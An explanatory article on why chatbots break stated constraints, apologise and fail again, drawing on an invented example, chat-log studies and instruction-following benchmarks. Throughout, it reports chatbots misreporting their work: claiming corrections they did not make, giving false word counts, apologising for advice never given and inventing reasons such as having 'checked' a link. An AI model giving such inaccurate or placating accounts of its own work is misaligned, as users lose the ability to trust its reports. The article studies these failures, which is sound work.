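# Why Chatbots Fail to Follow Instructions, Apologise and Fail Again

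## What is the apology-and-retry loop?

A chatbot is a general-purpose conversational product built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People often give a chatbot a task with conditions, or constraints, such as a length, a format or a word to avoid. An apology-and-retry loop is a series of turns (messages from either side) in which the output breaks a constraint, the user objects, and the chatbot apologises and produces another version that also fails. The apology can be fluent and can even describe the error correctly, which makes the next failure harder to understand.

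### A constructed example

In this invented exchange, a user who sells desk lamps asks a chatbot for a product description of exactly 50 words, with no bullet points and without the word "innovative".

The first draft has 63 words and opens by calling the lamp innovative. The user points out both problems. The chatbot apologises and writes a second draft, which it says has exactly 50 words and no longer contains the forbidden word. The word is gone, but the draft has 57 words. The user gives the correct count. The chatbot apologises again and writes a third draft, which does have 50 words but is arranged as four bullet points. The user objects to the bullet points. In its fourth reply, the chatbot apologises for them and for the length of the third draft, which it now wrongly gives as 48 words. It then offers a plain paragraph of "exactly 50 words" that has 54.

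| Draft | Actual word count | Constraint broken | What the chatbot stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | Length, forbidden word | Nothing about length or wording |
| 2 | 57 | Length | 50 words, "innovative" removed |
| 3 | 50 | No bullet points | 50 words |
| 4 | 54 | Length | 50 words, and only 48 in draft 3 |

Seven of the twelve individual checks pass (three constraints, four drafts), yet the user still has nothing to publish.

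Four different things go wrong here, and a user needs different evidence to spot each. All four drafts break a stated constraint, which anyone can see by comparing the draft with the request. Another fault is in the message around the draft, where the chatbot claims a correction it did not make. A user who trusts the chatbot's word count for the second draft will paste 57 words into a form that accepts 50. That draft would have caused less trouble if the chatbot had reported 57 words or given no figure.

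The third draft is the right length for the first time, but its layout, which was right in the first two drafts, is now wrong. A user who checks only what they last complained about will miss the new mistake.

The chatbot also contradicts an earlier answer. It had correctly said that the third draft was 50 words long, but when the user complained about something else, it replaced that figure with a wrong one. Detecting the contradiction requires comparing two replies. Because a chatbot can contradict itself without breaking a constraint, and can also break one without making a false claim about it, evidence about one failure does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a test that counts words measures broken constraints but not false assurances.

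### What the model reads and writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that may be a whole word or part of one. The model computes how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Within a single reply, the model can only add text, including text that retracts what it wrote earlier. It cannot go back and cut seven words from a 57-word draft, as a human editor could.

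Many current models generate reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says models use these reasoning tokens to plan the response. The model can draft and count before it starts the visible answer, although it also generates the reasoning one token at a time.

The model does not retain a conversation between turns. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless", so the software has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. A developer can let OpenAI's servers store the conversation instead, but the earlier tokens still count as input, and OpenAI bills for them every time. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the same arrangement, in which the input at each turn is the whole conversation history plus the latest message, and the reply becomes part of the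 next input. In the lamp example, the model's input for the fourth draft therefore contains the original request, three failed drafts, three complaints and two apologies. All of that text, including the failed drafts, can influence the fourth draft.

The model can take in only a limited amount of text, up to a million tokens for the larger current Claude models. As a conversation approaches the limit, a product may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, and an early instruction could be lost. This cannot explain the failure with the lamp description, because the whole exchange is only a few hundred words long and the model receives the full request for 50 words at every attempt.

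Claude also receives instructions that the user did not write. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the company that users do not normally see in the chat. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the version dated 9 November, asks for brief and concise responses, permits bullet points where they help with clarity, and tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A request like the lamp seller's is therefore added to existing rules about length, layout and vocabulary, which may conflict with it. The prompt also tells Claude to own its mistakes and work to fix them, without "excessive apology". In long conversations, Anthropic may add a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions.

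Claude's published system prompt is not complete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude about a rule missing from the published prompt, and Claude described further blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A chatbot's description of its own input is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic confirms that some chats, including those with web search, use versions of the prompt that it does not publish. An outsider looking at a failed reply therefore often cannot tell exactly which instructions the model received.

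Preference training pushes a model toward replies that human or automated raters prefer. Lambert describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers start with a model that can already follow users' questions. They collect people's preferences between alternative replies and use them to train a reward model, which predicts those preferences. The first model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model replaces human judges because asking people about every reply would cost too much.

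Lambert regards this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. It is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Another part rewards models on tasks with checkable answers, and developers could in principle use it for word counts.

A rater can see at a glance that a reply is courteous, but has to count the words to confirm that a paragraph has exactly 50. Training on such judgments may well improve the apology more than the word count, though this is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result. It may also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

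### Why an apology does not teach the model anything

When a chatbot apologises for a mistake, it does not learn anything lasting from it, as a person usually would. A language model's lasting learning is stored in its weights, the numerical values that determine how likely each next token is. Training sets these weights, and conversations do not change them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, after which it learns nothing from its conversations with users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* makes the same point about Claude.

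So neither the apology nor the user's correction changes the model that writes the next draft. A company may train a later model on stored conversations where its terms permit, but that doesn't affect the current conversation. OpenAI, for example, requires explicit consent to train on data that customers send through its developer interface. Companies also replace the models behind their products, and the Oxford group notes that the public knows little about when they do this. If a chatbot handles the lamp description better next month, the reason is more likely to be a new model than last month's apology.

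The apology becomes part of the conversation history, which the model reads at the next turn like any other text. This can help the next attempt if the apology correctly identifies the problem, such as the draft being seven words too long, but general regret about failing to meet expectations provides very little useful information. The chatbot can also write "I have now corrected the length" without having counted the words, because the model generates that sentence in the same way as it generates the product description.

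A chatbot may apologise even when it has made no error. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* describes a test in which the user opened a new conversation and complained that ChatGPT had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT had made no such recommendation, but it apologised and explained that it had relied too heavily on superficial traits. It also apologised after a more believable complaint, about advice to plant radishes too late in the season. It gave reasons for this advice, which it had never given, and promised to do better with radishes in future.

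Microsoft's Copilot behaved similarly in an October 2024 exchange reported in *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025). The user complained that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot apologised and offered to put things right before being told what the question had been. Magnus and colleagues argue that current chatbot apologies indicate nothing about future behaviour, though they allow that a better system might one day credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. They caution that different versions of a chatbot, or the same version at different times, will give different results. Even so, a few cases are enough to show that an apology does not prove the model has found a mistake.

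Some products complicate this a little by saving notes from past conversations and making them available in later ones. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026, Claude's memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans, and users can edit or delete what it holds. Transformer describes these notes as a separate store of information that Claude can consult, much like a file attachment. If the product saves a note that the lamp seller dislikes bullet points, the note may help in a later conversation, but only as more text for the model to read. The model's weights don't change. AI Weirdness is right that the radish promise wouldn't affect a new conversation, unless a saved note carries it over.

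### An old pattern that persists

None of this is new. The published cases below are examples, and they don't measure how often the problem occurs, because in each one someone either went looking for failures or ran into one.

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Borji (2023) catalogued its errors in *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, drawing mainly on examples from Twitter. Borji notes that when a user tells ChatGPT an answer is wrong, it may apologise, admit to possible confusion, correct the answer or stick to it. In one example similar to the 50-word problem, ChatGPT could not produce a sentence whose fourth word began with "y". It also failed ten times in a row on an unusual programming puzzle that involved printing a grid of values in a spiral from the centre outward. Borji supplied a sample input and output for five of those attempts.

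One of Borji's dialogues shows how an apology can leave the original error in place. A user asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. ChatGPT answered no, then gave densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, which mean the answer is yes. It added that Saturn is less than half as dense as Jupiter, which is nearly right (the figures give 52%). When the user pointed out the contradiction, ChatGPT apologised and withdrew the remark about Saturn. It said it should have written that Jupiter is less than half as dense as Earth, which is true but irrelevant to the question. The part of the reply that Borji prints does not correct the false claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn.

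The same thing happens to ordinary users. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examines a logged conversation in which a user asked for the driver page for an Acer laptop. Told that its link was wrong again, ChatGPT apologised and gave another, supposedly from Acer's Japanese site. That link was also wrong. ChatGPT apologised again and suggested that the address might have changed since it last checked, although it had not checked anything. Erdal attributes such explanations to the model having no memory of why it generated an earlier reply. This is slightly less true of some newer products. Anthropic's developer interface keeps its recent models' earlier reasoning in the conversation history by default, so some of it remains available as text. Erdal found the conversation by searching for signs of trouble, including consecutive apologies, so it does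 not show how common such exchanges are.

In the most compressed case, from January 2026, the loop ran five times within a single response. *Strange Habits of LLMs* (2026) describes a writer asking ChatGPT for help with a bug in an app, apparently with an instruction not to use a dollar sign. ChatGPT restated the rule, broke it, apologised and started again, without any complaint or other message from the user between attempts. The writer blames a strong habit from the training data, made worse by each failed attempt left in the text. That is a reasonable guess about one incident, but the writer did not test it.

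## How often do conversations with chatbots run into trouble?

Roughly half of ordinary conversations with Claude contain some difficulty, according to a team at Stanford University. The difficulties range from a misread abbreviation to a task that fails outright. It is not known how many of these conversations involve Claude apologising and then failing again.

### The Stanford count

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website. Anthropic drew them at random from chats on its Free, Pro and Max plans between 25 April and 9 May 2026, leaving out those that broke its usage policies (under 5%). The sample also excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Claude does longer tasks with less supervision.

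To protect users' privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude. A language model in Clio answers each question about each conversation, and the software groups similar answers into clusters. The researchers received the size and description of each cluster, and figures on how the answers to different questions overlapped.

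One question was whether the conversation contained "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment". Friction means any event that slows the user's progress toward a goal. The examples listed in the question were misunderstandings, incorrect outputs, unmet expectations, rounds of clarification and failed attempts. The answer was yes for 124,224 conversations, or 49.7%.

The threshold for counting an exchange as friction is low. Shao and colleagues illustrate their labels with public ChatGPT conversations. In one, ChatGPT misreads an ambiguous abbreviation, the user explains, and ChatGPT rewrites the text. That counts as friction, just as four failed drafts of a lamp description would.

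The labelling model also classified the main source of friction in each case. The most common was a combination of a vague request and a wrong guess, which made each other worse.

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request and wrong guess together | 42.0% | about 21% |
| Model alone | 38.6% | about 19% |
| User alone | 19.4% | about 10% |

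When only the user caused the friction, the request nearly always left out information needed to produce what the user wanted. When only the model caused it, the main reasons were limits on what it could do (28.5% of conversations with friction) and invented information (8.3%).

The study does not separately count replies that break a constraint, such as a word limit. A request for exactly 50 words is clear, so a 57-word reply would presumably be classed as a limit on what the model could do. That category would also include failures unrelated to instructions, such as being unable to open a link.

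In older logs, chatbots seldom asked what the user meant, which may be one reason vague requests and wrong guesses so often go together. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The chatbots asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%.

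The same researchers then built a test from real opening requests that they expected the user would need to follow with a correction, clarification or addition. Seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a suitable question about 2% of the time when the test required one.

### What users did, and how it ended

When friction arose on Claude.ai, users usually tried to fix it. In 49.7% of the conversations with friction (coincidentally also the overall friction rate), they attempted a repair by correcting the misunderstanding or error directly, or by supplying something that was missing. In 22.3% they reworded the request, and in only 0.8% they started again within the same chat. Some users left Claude to fix the problem, giving it only a terse command or a vague complaint, and others dropped the subject.

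The labelling model also judged whether the friction was productive, unproductive or mixed. Results varied widely with what the user did.

| What the user did | How the friction ended |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% productive |
| Asked for simpler output | 80.3% productive |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% productive |
| Asked questions to find the misunderstanding | 67.1% productive |
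| Any kind of repair | 61.8% productive |
| Changed the wording of the request | 19.8% unproductive |
| Reworded the request after image removal | 40.4% unproductive |

The percentages for rewording are on a different scale from the others. Outcomes were unproductive in 19.8% of cases, but some of the other 80.2% were mixed rather than productive. In one illustrative conversation with a mixed outcome, a user learning Thai questions ChatGPT's phrase for "I'm hungry" and gets a useful explanation of another phrase, but ChatGPT then muddles its terms.

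Friction can also be "productive" without leading to the right output. It qualifies if it leads to clarification, refinement, better understanding or improved output, and the user and Claude make progress. If a lamp seller learned after four drafts that the chatbot counts words badly, that friction could arguably qualify even if the seller still had no 50-word description.

The table doesn't show which tactics work best, because people used them on different problems. Someone who can correct a factual error already knows the answer, and the error may have been easy to fix. Rewording a request after an image has gone may fail simply because Claude lacks the image. To learn whether precise feedback helps, researchers would need an experiment that gives different feedback on the same failure.

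### How reliable the labels are

For each question, the researchers labelled only ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the results with labels from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The two sets of labels agreed 56% of the time at first. The researchers then refined the questions until agreement reached 100%, but they used the same ten conversations, so this is weak evidence that the labels are accurate elsewhere. They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. They mostly were, but that test could not show whether the answers were right.

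Privacy rules prevented Shao and colleagues from checking any label against the Claude.ai conversations. They expect a small number of misclassifications and note that Claude users may differ from users of other chatbots. The 49.7% is best read as a rough estimate for one company's chatbot over about two weeks.

A user who gives up after a third failed draft can also look, in the log, much like one who got what they wanted. The Stanford team could not see when users opened a new chat to try again. Shaikh and colleagues could track these restarts because WildChat identifies returning users. Among people with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.8% on Claude.ai, but it suggests that the Stanford team could not see most restarts. Some users do show annoyance before they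 leave. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) lists expressed frustration among the strongest negative predictors of continued use in student ChatGPT logs.

### What users complain about

In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) paid 107 people to look through their recent ChatGPT conversations, pick out replies that had dissatisfied them and say what had gone wrong. After discarding unsuitable entries, the researchers had 377 replies from 94 people, all written by GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. Participants submitted only conversations that had disappointed them, so the results describe kinds of dissatisfaction but cannot show how often it occurs.

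The most common complaint, at 32.2% of all complaints, was that ChatGPT had not reflected the user's intent, instruction or context. The next most common were about overly general or unoriginal replies (20.5%), disappointing format or attitude (20.3%) and inaccurate information (15.9%). One reply could receive several complaints.

Ignored instructions have no category of their own here. The largest category groups them with misunderstood intentions and missing context, and the format category covers length, structure and tone. A participant annoyed by a 57-word description could reasonably have chosen either. Adding the two categories together would not isolate ignored instructions, since both contain many complaints unrelated to a stated constraint.

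*WildFeedback* (2024) sorts signs of dissatisfaction in chat logs and places 3.86% of cases in a category called "Ignored", for queries that the chatbot overlooked or did not address sufficiently. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots break constraints, because a chatbot that writes a lamp description of the wrong length has not overlooked the query.

Kim and colleagues also asked what users did next. In about a third of cases they did nothing. When they acted, they most often spelled out what they wanted in more detail, which they rated 6.0 out of 10 for effectiveness. They rated pointing out or correcting errors 4.2 and repeating the request 4.0.

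Most of the dissatisfactions in the paper remained unresolved, but its figures for how many are inconsistent. The headline result is 72%. However, users tried to fix about 66% of the problems and succeeded in about 58% of those attempts, which would leave about 62% unresolved.

The Claude.ai results look much better, with 76.8% of conversations ending productively after the user corrected a factual error. Models improved a great deal between the two studies, but the method of judging outcomes also changed. Kim and colleagues asked users whether their problem had gone away, while the Stanford figures come from a language model reading the conversation. It is hard to say how much of the difference reflects better chatbots without a study that uses both methods on the same conversations.

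### Failures that users do not mention

Studies of complaints miss failures that users don't notice or don't bother to mention. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to find failures in WildChat conversations and to judge whether the user had reacted. Users had not reacted to 79% of the failures.

That figure partly reflects how people use chatbots. Most WildChat conversations consist of one request and one reply, so they contain no later message in which the user could object. In conversations with more than one exchange, the invisible share was 50%, so a company that relied on complaints to find failures there would still miss about half of them.

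Users can easily miss it when a chatbot ignores an instruction. Potts and Sudhof describe conversations in which the user corrects one error but does not notice that the chatbot has dropped another requirement. A seller could similarly miss the bullet points in the third lamp description.

The paper doesn't report what share of conversations involved ignored instructions, and its failure count would miss some of them. An earlier version tagged 18% of 168,563 conversations as failing to achieve the user's goal. Its example of an "acceptable" conversation with a manageable problem is a writer who asked for a 50-word summary and got 100 words. The same reply would be useless to someone filling in a form with a strict word limit.

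Newer models do much better on single requests. Potts and Sudhof gave the prompts from 2,000 one-exchange WildChat conversations to four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The original ChatGPT replies had failed 41.7% of the time, while each newer model failed less than 10% of the time. Opus 4.6 graded the replies, including its own, which is a reason for some caution, but the drop is large.

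Sonnet went ahead without a needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% for the original replies. But it gave the user more than they had asked for in 27.9% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the originals. Although extra material is sometimes welcome, it can also violate a request for a short reply.

The failure rate below 10% is for single replies. The finding of friction in half of all Claude.ai conversations covers any difficulty over a whole conversation, including those that the user and chatbot resolve. Longer conversations also offer more chances for something to go wrong. On Claude.ai, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the least consequential tasks and 12.4 for the most consequential.

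### What ChatGPT apologised for

Apologies in chat logs are another way to find trouble, because they often follow a user's objection. *ChatGPT for Code Refactoring* (AlOmar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 715 exchanges in which programmers asked ChatGPT to refactor code, that is, to improve its internal structure without changing what it does. The programmers had shared these exchanges on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code.

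ChatGPT apologised for four kinds of mistake: introducing bugs, misunderstanding the code or the request, failing to carry a change through to other parts of the program, and bad programming practice. One apology at least identified the problem. ChatGPT apologised for duplicating code that already existed elsewhere in the project and offered to reuse the existing version.

In the worst case the researchers describe, ChatGPT repeatedly apologised for misunderstandings, oversights and confusion, and a developer got a satisfactory answer only by persisting through 11 prompts.

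AlOmar and colleagues do not report how many exchanges contained an apology, or how often the next attempt succeeded. Developers also chose which conversations to share, and may have favoured useful ones. The study is therefore better evidence of what ChatGPT apologised for than of how often it apologised.

The researchers' own tests provided clear evidence of ignored instructions. They wrote a detailed template for refactoring requests, which told ChatGPT to create test cases and provide more than one version of the code. Most of the time, ChatGPT either ignored these two requirements or asked for another prompt if the user wanted the test cases. It also often failed to describe code changes in the requested format.

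The template still seems to have shortened conversations. The median was one turn, compared with three in the developers' original conversations. But shorter conversations aren't necessarily better, especially if ChatGPT has skipped part of the task.

### How common is the loop itself?

Potts and Sudhof come closest to describing the loop with their term "death spiral", a conversation in which the user keeps asking or correcting and the chatbot keeps producing much the same output. The definition does not require an apology. Their ranking of failure patterns covers only invisible failures, so it leaves out conversations in which the user openly objected, as the lamp seller did. Their test of newer models used single exchanges, in which a loop cannot develop.

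Shaikh and colleagues give a rougher estimate, based on counts of messages in which users corrected the chatbot, reworded a request or started again. About 18% of user messages in WildChat and Bing Chat were repairs and 5% were rewordings. In a comparison set of conversations between two people, one of whom played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%. The comparison is only approximate because the tasks differed.

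These corrective messages tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance of one at the start was 12%, but after one corrective message, the chance of another rose to 30%. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Multiplying the two probabilities suggests that about 4% of WildChat conversations and 3% of Bing Chat conversations opened with two corrective messages in a row.

That calculation gives a sense of scale for chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail, apologise and fail again. It misses runs that began later in a conversation, which would make the true figure higher. It also includes cases where users changed their minds or had given too little information, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot apologised. The runs don't prove that one failure caused the next, since a difficult or vague request could cause both.

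To count these loops properly, researchers would have to list the constraints in each request, check every draft against them, and record each apology that came before another failure. A short program could check word limits and forbidden words, but a human or a language model would have to judge tone or suitability for an audience. Anthropic could use Clio to look for repeated failures. The Stanford team asked what the friction was, where it came from, whether it was productive and how the user responded, but not how many times the chatbot had failed.

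## How reliably do chatbots follow stated constraints?

Current chatbots meet most ordinary requirements, but they often miss at least one when a request contains several. They have more trouble with exact form, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, than with tone or audience. Unlike the chat logs, benchmarks let researchers measure how often chatbots fail, because each benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks whose requirements are known in advance.

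### How researchers check a reply

Researchers call a constraint verifiable if a short program can check it. The program returns the same result every time and gives no partial credit. If the request is for exactly 50 words, a 48-word description fails just as a 200-word one does.

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, established this method. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types. IFEval is now mostly of historical interest because the leading models score close to 100%, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *COMPLEXIF*. IFBench, a 2025 successor by Pyatkin and colleagues, tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules as well as practised ones. It has 58 new types of constraint, separate from those supplied for training. Scores are lower on IFBench. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranks Grok 4.3 first in its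 *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%.

Checking whether a chatbot followed a semantic instruction, such as writing for teenage readers, takes judgment. Researchers usually write yes/no questions about the response and have another language model answer them. In AdvancedIF, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, people wrote both the prompts and the questions, and a model answered the questions.

Models are less dependable judges than programs. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B judge the same replies. Changing the judge shifted the share of tasks that a model passed by 7.1 points on average, but barely changed the ranking of the models. Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of individual items, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance because most items pass.

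Judge models can also be too lenient. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with those of human annotators, who had marked 78 of 305 responses as failures. Given the whole document, the judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 68 of the 78. Given only the relevant passage, it still accepted 45. Scores that rest on such a judge probably overstate the models' performance.

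Researchers have two common ways to combine these verdicts into a score. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the replies satisfy. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks in which the reply satisfies every constraint. In the lamp example, the constraint-level rate was 58% and the task-level rate was zero.

### How 14 models did on a hard test

Xu and colleagues released ComplexIF in November 2026, partly because older benchmarks had become too easy and mostly used single requests. Most of its tasks are conversations in which the user states constraints at different points. ComplexIF scores only the last reply, which must satisfy every constraint, including any from several turns earlier.

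The benchmark has two parts. The first contains 1,245 tasks, each with one to three format constraints that programs check. The second contains 1,471 tasks with a median of six requirements. Most of these requirements are semantic instructions that a model judges, but programs check about a fifth of the requirements.

| Model | Format: whole tasks | Format: single constraints | Semantic: whole tasks | Semantic: single items |
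|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 61.6% | 72.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 50.5% | 70.9% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 43.9% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 42.7% | 64.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 40.2% | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 38.3% | 71.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 38.4% | 69.7% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5% | 36.1% | 61.8% | 90.0% |
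| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2% | 34.1% | 63.7% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1% | 31.8% | 61.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 30.4% | 60.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8% | 27.3% | 56.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8% | 26.6% | 53.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 23.7% | 55.4% | 86.6% |
| Average | 25.1% | 37.5% | 64.5% | 90.6% |

The high failure rates on format constraints don't represent everyday use, because the constraints come from IFBench and many are things few people would ask for. One is to write a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. The Claude models and the open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) failed all 369 attempts. Another is to start each sentence with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 broke that rule in a poem by ending one sentence with "sea" and starting the next with "Sea-light".

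The tasks are possible, however. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if the strong model that helped to build it, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, had produced at least one fully correct reply in up to eight tries. Because one success was enough, a model can still fail most of the time on a task it is able to complete.

The semantic items, such as keeping to a persona or staying within a topic, are closer to what people normally want, and models met about nine in ten of them. Even so, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, missed something in nearly a quarter of the tasks.

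Letting a model reason before it answers helps a good deal. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5 27B's success rate on format tasks rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B's rose from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.1% at its highest. Reasoning also lengthened the average Qwen3.5 response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

Whether a model reasoned before answering also affects comparisons in the table. The Claude and Gemini models did, as did GPT-OSS 120B at a medium setting, but the other open-weight models did not. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have ranked second on format tasks, although that run also used different sampling settings.

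### How small failure rates add up

If a model meets each requirement with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all *k* requirements is *q*^*k*. At ComplexIF's average of 90.6% for semantic items, the chance of meeting six requirements is 0.906^6, or about 55%. To meet all six 90% of the time, a model would have to meet each one about 98.3% of the time.

The measured rates fall as tasks include more requirements, but more slowly than this calculation predicts. The predictions in the table below use 90.6% and the average number of items in each group of tasks.

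| Items in the task | Average number of items | Predicted task-level rate | Measured task-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2.3 | 80% | 75.7% |
| 4–6 | 5.1 | 60% | 71.7% |
| 7–9 | 7.9 | 46% | 64.5% |
| 10–14 | 11.4 | 32% | 42.1% |
| 15–20 | 16.5 | 20% | 28.3% |

Models did worse than predicted on the shortest tasks because their items were somewhat harder, and models met about 87% of them. In the other groups, models did better than predicted by 8 to 19 points.

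Part of the difference comes from averaging over models of different strength. If one model always complies and another never does, together they meet 50% of items and complete 50% of six-item tasks, while the formula gives less than 2%. But the gap remains for a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 met 94.5% of the semantic items. Given how many items each task had, the formula gives a pass rate of about 69%, but the model passed 76.5% of the tasks.

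The remainder suggests that failures cluster. A model that misunderstands a request may miss three requirements in one reply and none in the next, which spoils fewer tasks than missing one requirement in each of three replies. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with format constraints. Every model did better than predicted if failures were independent, by an average of 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. They attribute this to some tasks making all of their constraints harder to follow.

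*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested more directly whether models fail constraints independently. The study gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types that programs can check. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.1 and several versions of Llama. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva measured the correlation between failing one and failing the other. The average was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always fail together.

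The strongest correlations, around 0.5, arose because the constraints overlapped. An acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, needs a particular number of sentences, so a model that writes one too few fails both the acrostic and any rule about the sentence count. Vasileva found almost no pairs in which satisfying one constraint made the other harder to satisfy.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that one model meets each constraint in a set independently, though this usually slightly underestimates how often it meets them all. The estimate can be very inaccurate when it uses an average pooled across models. With eight constraints, the models Vasileva tested met 41% of individual constraints. Independence would predict that they met all eight in less than 0.1% of tasks (0.41 to the eighth power), but they did so in 5.7%. The strongest models probably account for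 most of those successes.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model, satisfied every constraint in at least half of the tasks with up to six constraints, but in fewer than half with seven. For 12 of the 15 models, the success rate fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Many of Vasileva's constraints are as odd as ComplexIF's (an essay without the letter "e", for example), so an ordinary user could probably add more requirements before the success rate fell that low.

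The two studies differ on whether adding constraints makes each one harder to follow. In Vasileva's results, the average pass rate for a single constraint starts at 72% and falls to about 92% of its previous level with each addition. In ComplexIF, the pass rate for single format constraints does not decline between one and three constraints, but the way Xu and colleagues selected tasks may hide a decline. They required that a strong model solve each task within eight tries. Few combinations of three very hard constraints would meet that requirement, so the tasks with more constraints may contain easier ones.

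Where the constraints apply also matters, because rules about one part of a document do little harm to other parts, at least for strong models. Goldstein and colleagues had models write documents with several sections and added constraints to only some of them. For strong models such as Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere lowered the score of an unchanged section by 1.5% or less. For the much weaker GPT-5 nano, the figure was 5.5%.

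### Do longer conversations make compliance worse?

ComplexIF found that length had no effect in conversations of four to ten user turns. Models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the final reply. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is satisfying several constraints at once, not remembering them.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, reached a gloomier conclusion using 50-turn conversations. They took their constraints from real chats with language models, then filtered out any that were too vague to judge, that applied to only a few kinds of task, or that models would satisfy without being told. The remaining constraints included "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". Simulated users then asked everyday questions, and a model judge checked every reply against all the constraints in force at that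 point.

The researchers tested 11 models: three versions of Qwen3, three of Gemma 3, two of GPT-OSS, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. Accuracy here means the share of replies that satisfied every active constraint.

| How the user gave the constraints | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
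| Three together at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, then two more over time | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure comes from conversations that begin with one constraint and end with three, so accuracy would fall even if the model followed each constraint equally reliably throughout. Conversations that start with three constraints make a fairer comparison, because both kinds have three in force by the later turns. After the third constraint was added, models did worse when the constraints had been introduced one at a time than when they had been given together, so staggering them seems to reduce accuracy somewhat in itself.

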